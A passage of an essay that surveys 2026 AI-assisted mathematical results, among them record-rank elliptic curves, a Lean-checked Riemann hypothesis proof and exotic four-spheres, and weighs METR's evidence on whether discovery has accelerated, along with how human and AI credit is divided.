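The origin of the method is much clearer in the search for unusual elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. One solution is (3, 5). The tangent line there meets the curve again at a point with fractional coordinates, where *x* = 129/100, and repeating such steps produces infinitely many more. This one starting point is enough to generate every solution in whole numbers or fractions, so the curve's *rank* is 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on. Nobody knows whether there is a limit to how high the rank can be.

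In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28. He and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days of each other. According to Bischoff's *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, they used a relatively simple prompt, though both knew the field well. Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li then found a curve of rank at least 32. On 17 October, theHigherGeometer (2026) posted its equation, which has coefficients of 71 and 106 digits.

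A November article in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new curves came from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006. Elkies found a surface that produces curves of unusually high rank when sliced in the right way, so searchers can concentrate on promising curves. Even so, Li estimates that he and others have examined about 10¹⁹ curves, three of which have a rank of at least 32.

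People therefore supplied both the main ingredient and the method, and AI helped apply them on a much larger scale. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb told Quanta that AI is now a real participant, but that a human constructed the crucial geometric object two decades ago. For years Elkies's surface was the only useful one, but Li has found several others since August.

This case also shows how a benchmark can reward something other than what its designers wanted. In *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, one of Epoch AI's open problems, the task is to find a curve of rank at least 30. A solver submits the curve and 30 independent points on it. A program can check the points, but not whether the search for them involved a new idea. Epoch AI hoped that an AI solution would come from "a useful new idea", but it marked the problem solved after Alpöge and Howell's result because the rules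 require only the curve.

Lewis Combes, a mathematician at the University of Sydney who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, half-expected Anthropic to advertise a secret technique by releasing a new record every week after the first two. None came, and he took this as evidence that nobody has such a technique. His collaborator Blair Butler thinks that deciding whether ranks have an upper bound will take a new idea. The lack of that idea is a limit on current AI, but mathematicians have not found it either.

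### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 37,607,912,018 prime numbers below a trillion. The standard estimate is too high by only about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the range, and the square root of a trillion is a million. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about where the related zeta function equals zero. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

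Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proves the hypothesis. They expressed "full confidence" in the result, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

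The proof adapts an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that there cannot be too many points of some kind, Stepanov's argument uses a function that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, even when repeated zeros count more than once. If it has an *m*-fold zero at every point, there can be at most

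*d*/*m*

points. A degree of 1,000 and ten-fold zeros would allow at most 100 points, whereas single zeros would allow 1,000. Repetition, or *multiplicity*, is what makes the argument strong. Detecting it normally requires derivatives, and whole numbers have nothing that obviously plays that role.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account of how they got around this. Alpöge thought of combining two very different ideas that already appeared together in a simplified "toy" setting. He guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem, and from there Claude increasingly took the lead. The toy setting had led them to consider chains of *theta lifts*. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries, and each lift in the chain imitates some of the missing multiplicity. For a sum over the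 whole numbers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts, which would be a thousand lifts for a million numbers. Alpöge expected the proposal to astonish other mathematicians.

Nearly all the ingredients seem to have existed already. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. At least one ingredient was very recent. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a "Stepanov determinant", and ends on 16 November. A model whose training data ended before October could not have learned of that result in pretraining, so it presumably got the result from a prompt or a search.

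Alpöge chose which ideas to combine and found a promising place to combine them, and Claude worked out much of how to do it. Alpöge says he had little mastery of the branch of number theory that the later steps required, so he could not simply have dictated them. Torres reports that Quanta contrasted this work, which involved months of repeated guidance from an expert, with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

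This division of credit is based on one participant's recollections, and that participant works for the company that makes Claude. Nobody can yet check it against a readable proof. The Lean code proves the hypothesis but does not record who thought of which step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, also cited by Torres, expects that extracting the ideas from the code will take years.

### Exotic four-dimensional spheres

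Topologists treat two spaces as the same if one can be continuously stretched and bent into the other. A stricter standard also requires the change to be smooth, with no creases or corners. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in six papers dated 4 December 2026 by constructing counterexamples, called *exotic* spheres.

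Failing to find a smooth match between two spaces does not prove that none exists, so mathematicians use an *invariant*, something they can calculate from a space that must come out the same for any two spaces that match. If the results differ, the spaces do not match. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026) describes the two routes the papers take to such a difference.

The first route starts from *Khovanov homology*, an invariant of knots and links. *Skein lasagna modules* extend it to four-dimensional spaces by studying surfaces inside them. OpenAI's model built surfaces from pairs of parallel tori (doughnut shapes) with opposite orientations, and showed that their behavior distinguishes the new spheres from the ordinary one. The second route counts *non-abelian monopoles*, solutions to a set of equations that mathematicians borrowed from physics.

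Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich defined lasagna modules. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) says that the first route follows a research programme that Morrison helped develop. The model therefore had the modules and an outline of how to use them, much as if it had received a method hint. It still had to find the right spaces and surfaces and complete a proof that people had not managed to complete.

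Only the second route has a Lean proof so far. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), this proof covers the existence of one exotic sphere, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, but not the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many. Morrison has started a public project to formalise the lasagna argument and has invited people to use their AI systems to work on it.

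### Has the rate of discovery increased?

Famous results show what AI can do, but not how much it adds to discovery as a whole. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in the overall rate of discovery in software security, mathematics and optimisation, including discoveries for which AI received no credit. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

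The clearest increase is in discoveries of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker might exploit. The last column below converts the 2026 figures to a yearly rate.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cURL** | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| **OpenSSL** | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| **Firefox** | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
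| **Microsoft** | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

Many of these flaws matter little. In cURL, a program for transferring data, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were low-severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. METR also cites the security company VulnCheck, which found that the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers were known to exploit grew by only 10%.

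Most security flaws in software are familiar kinds, so finding one seldom requires a new concept. The hard part is noticing it in a large program. Anthropic reported that engineers with no security training asked its Mythos Preview model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning. METR cautions that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying its answer.

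Mathematics has sped up too, but it is harder to say by how much. New papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, although more papers need not mean more important results. Lists of open problems avoid this difficulty because people compiled them in advance. Mathematicians resolved just under two problems a year from Ben Green's list of 100 from 2019 to 2025. In the following months, people and AI settled two more and half of a third, and AI was involved in one and a half of these. By contrast, METR found no solution credited to AI among the 78 entries in the Open Problems Project, a computational geometry list.

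Bischoff reports that in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on which METR had recorded no AI success. The same month, Mackenzie (2026) reported in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* that AI had overtaken a human record connected with the twin prime conjecture. METR's earlier verdict that mathematics had accelerated only "somewhat" was reasonable for its time but is probably too cautious now.

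METR examined seven histories of optimisation and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The seven include the nanoGPT speedrun, the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and the theoretical bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. AI had contributed five improvements to the speedrun, but the speedrun's rate of progress had not clearly changed. People made every improvement to the matrix bound, an exponent that has fallen only from 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010.

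This is surprising because optimisation results are easy to check reliably, for example by measuring whether a program runs faster. METR mentions a January 2026 experiment in which a simple model improved the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial cost. Easy, reliable checks alone are evidently not enough to speed up a whole field.

METR suggests several explanations. Companies may have spent far more money on finding vulnerabilities, models may be better suited to it, or the records may be poor. Companies may also keep their improvements to AI software secret, which would make progress look slower than it is. The easy gains may also be gone, since people have competed to improve Stockfish and the speedrun for years, while a great deal of software had never been closely inspected.

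### Announced successes and unreported failures

A list of discoveries makes the systems look more reliable than they are, because companies rarely announce that a model has failed to solve a famous problem. If a company tries 4,000 problems and its model has a 1% chance of solving each one, it will have about 40 solutions to publish, and a reader who sees only these might think the model can solve almost anything. OpenAI did better than that, since the 372 results that Leech and colleagues describe cover about 9% of the problems it tried, but the other 91% received much less attention.

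The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection because people had named it as a test of very advanced AI for decades before a model solved it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, contrasts it with earlier results, where one could wonder whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in about 2035. Even so, one success does not show how often the same approach would work on other problems of similar difficulty.

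All five cases in the table could be checked reliably by calculation, expert referees or Lean. METR observes that problems with a single numerical measure of progress are usually easy to check, and that most science has no such measure. The successes are therefore poor evidence about work such as proposing a better theory of ageing, where a model might have equally good ideas but nobody would know for years.

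There is also a bias towards *constructions*, results that consist of finding an object with some property. Four of the five are constructions, and only the Riemann hypothesis required a proof that something holds without exception. Constructions suit a system that can generate and test many candidates. They may also suit problems where experts believed the opposite and so spent little time searching. These cases fit well with Weitzman's argument that the bottleneck is processing combinations, since the ingredients were available and nobody had tried the right combination. The remaining problems may be of a different kind.

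### Proofs and concepts

Even a perfect record on open problems would leave part of mathematics untested. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, argued in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) that proving theorems is often not the hard part of a mathematician's job. He made this argument in April 2026, shortly before the first of these discoveries. His example is a theorem from one of his own unpublished papers, which was straightforward to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and inventing a framework in which it was easy to express.

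Bessis later used one of those definitions to prove the *K*(π, 1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a well-known problem in his field. The proof made his reputation, but he thinks the definitions were the better mathematics. He blames the mismatch on a culture that rewards hard proofs and gives no credit for definitions or explanations. If he is right, AI could take over the part of mathematics that earns prizes and leave much of the subject untouched, as he suggests in his subtitle, "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it".

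*Illustration beyond Proof* (Stange and Harriss, 2026) describes mathematical illustration as one of the things mathematicians do beyond writing proofs. Shalyt and colleagues, writing about physics, found no case of AI introducing a new principle or mathematical framework.

The five discoveries mostly relied on existing concepts. People had already invented the towers of number fields, Elkies's surface and lasagna modules. The Jacobian counterexample is a formula, and people supplied the explanation for it. In each case, the new contribution was an unexpected use of existing concepts or a very large search with them.

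The Riemann proof is the best candidate for an exception. Alpöge describes some of the ideas in the toy setting as new, and a chain of lifts whose length grows with the problem may become a concept others can use. Torres reports that two number theorists, Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano, have already discussed what the new ideas might open up. For now, though, the proof exists only as code. In Torres's summary, Tao places it at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean.

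Proofs and concepts are also harder to separate than Bessis's example suggests. When Alon and colleagues rewrote the unit distance proof, they organised it around two general lemmas, which they identify as its key novelty. They also drew out a consequence about writing numbers as sums of two squares, a subject with no obvious connection to points on a plane. A proof can therefore contain the beginnings of a concept that nobody has named yet, and its readers may be the ones who recognise it.

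It is too early to conclude that AI cannot produce such concepts, because the value of a definition becomes clear through how others later use it. Bessis's definitions later appeared in a 700-page book by other mathematicians, and no AI result of 2026 has had time for that. A convincing case would be a definition that a model introduced and mathematicians then adopted for problems the model had never worked on. Checking for this would take years, and a proof assistant could not do it.
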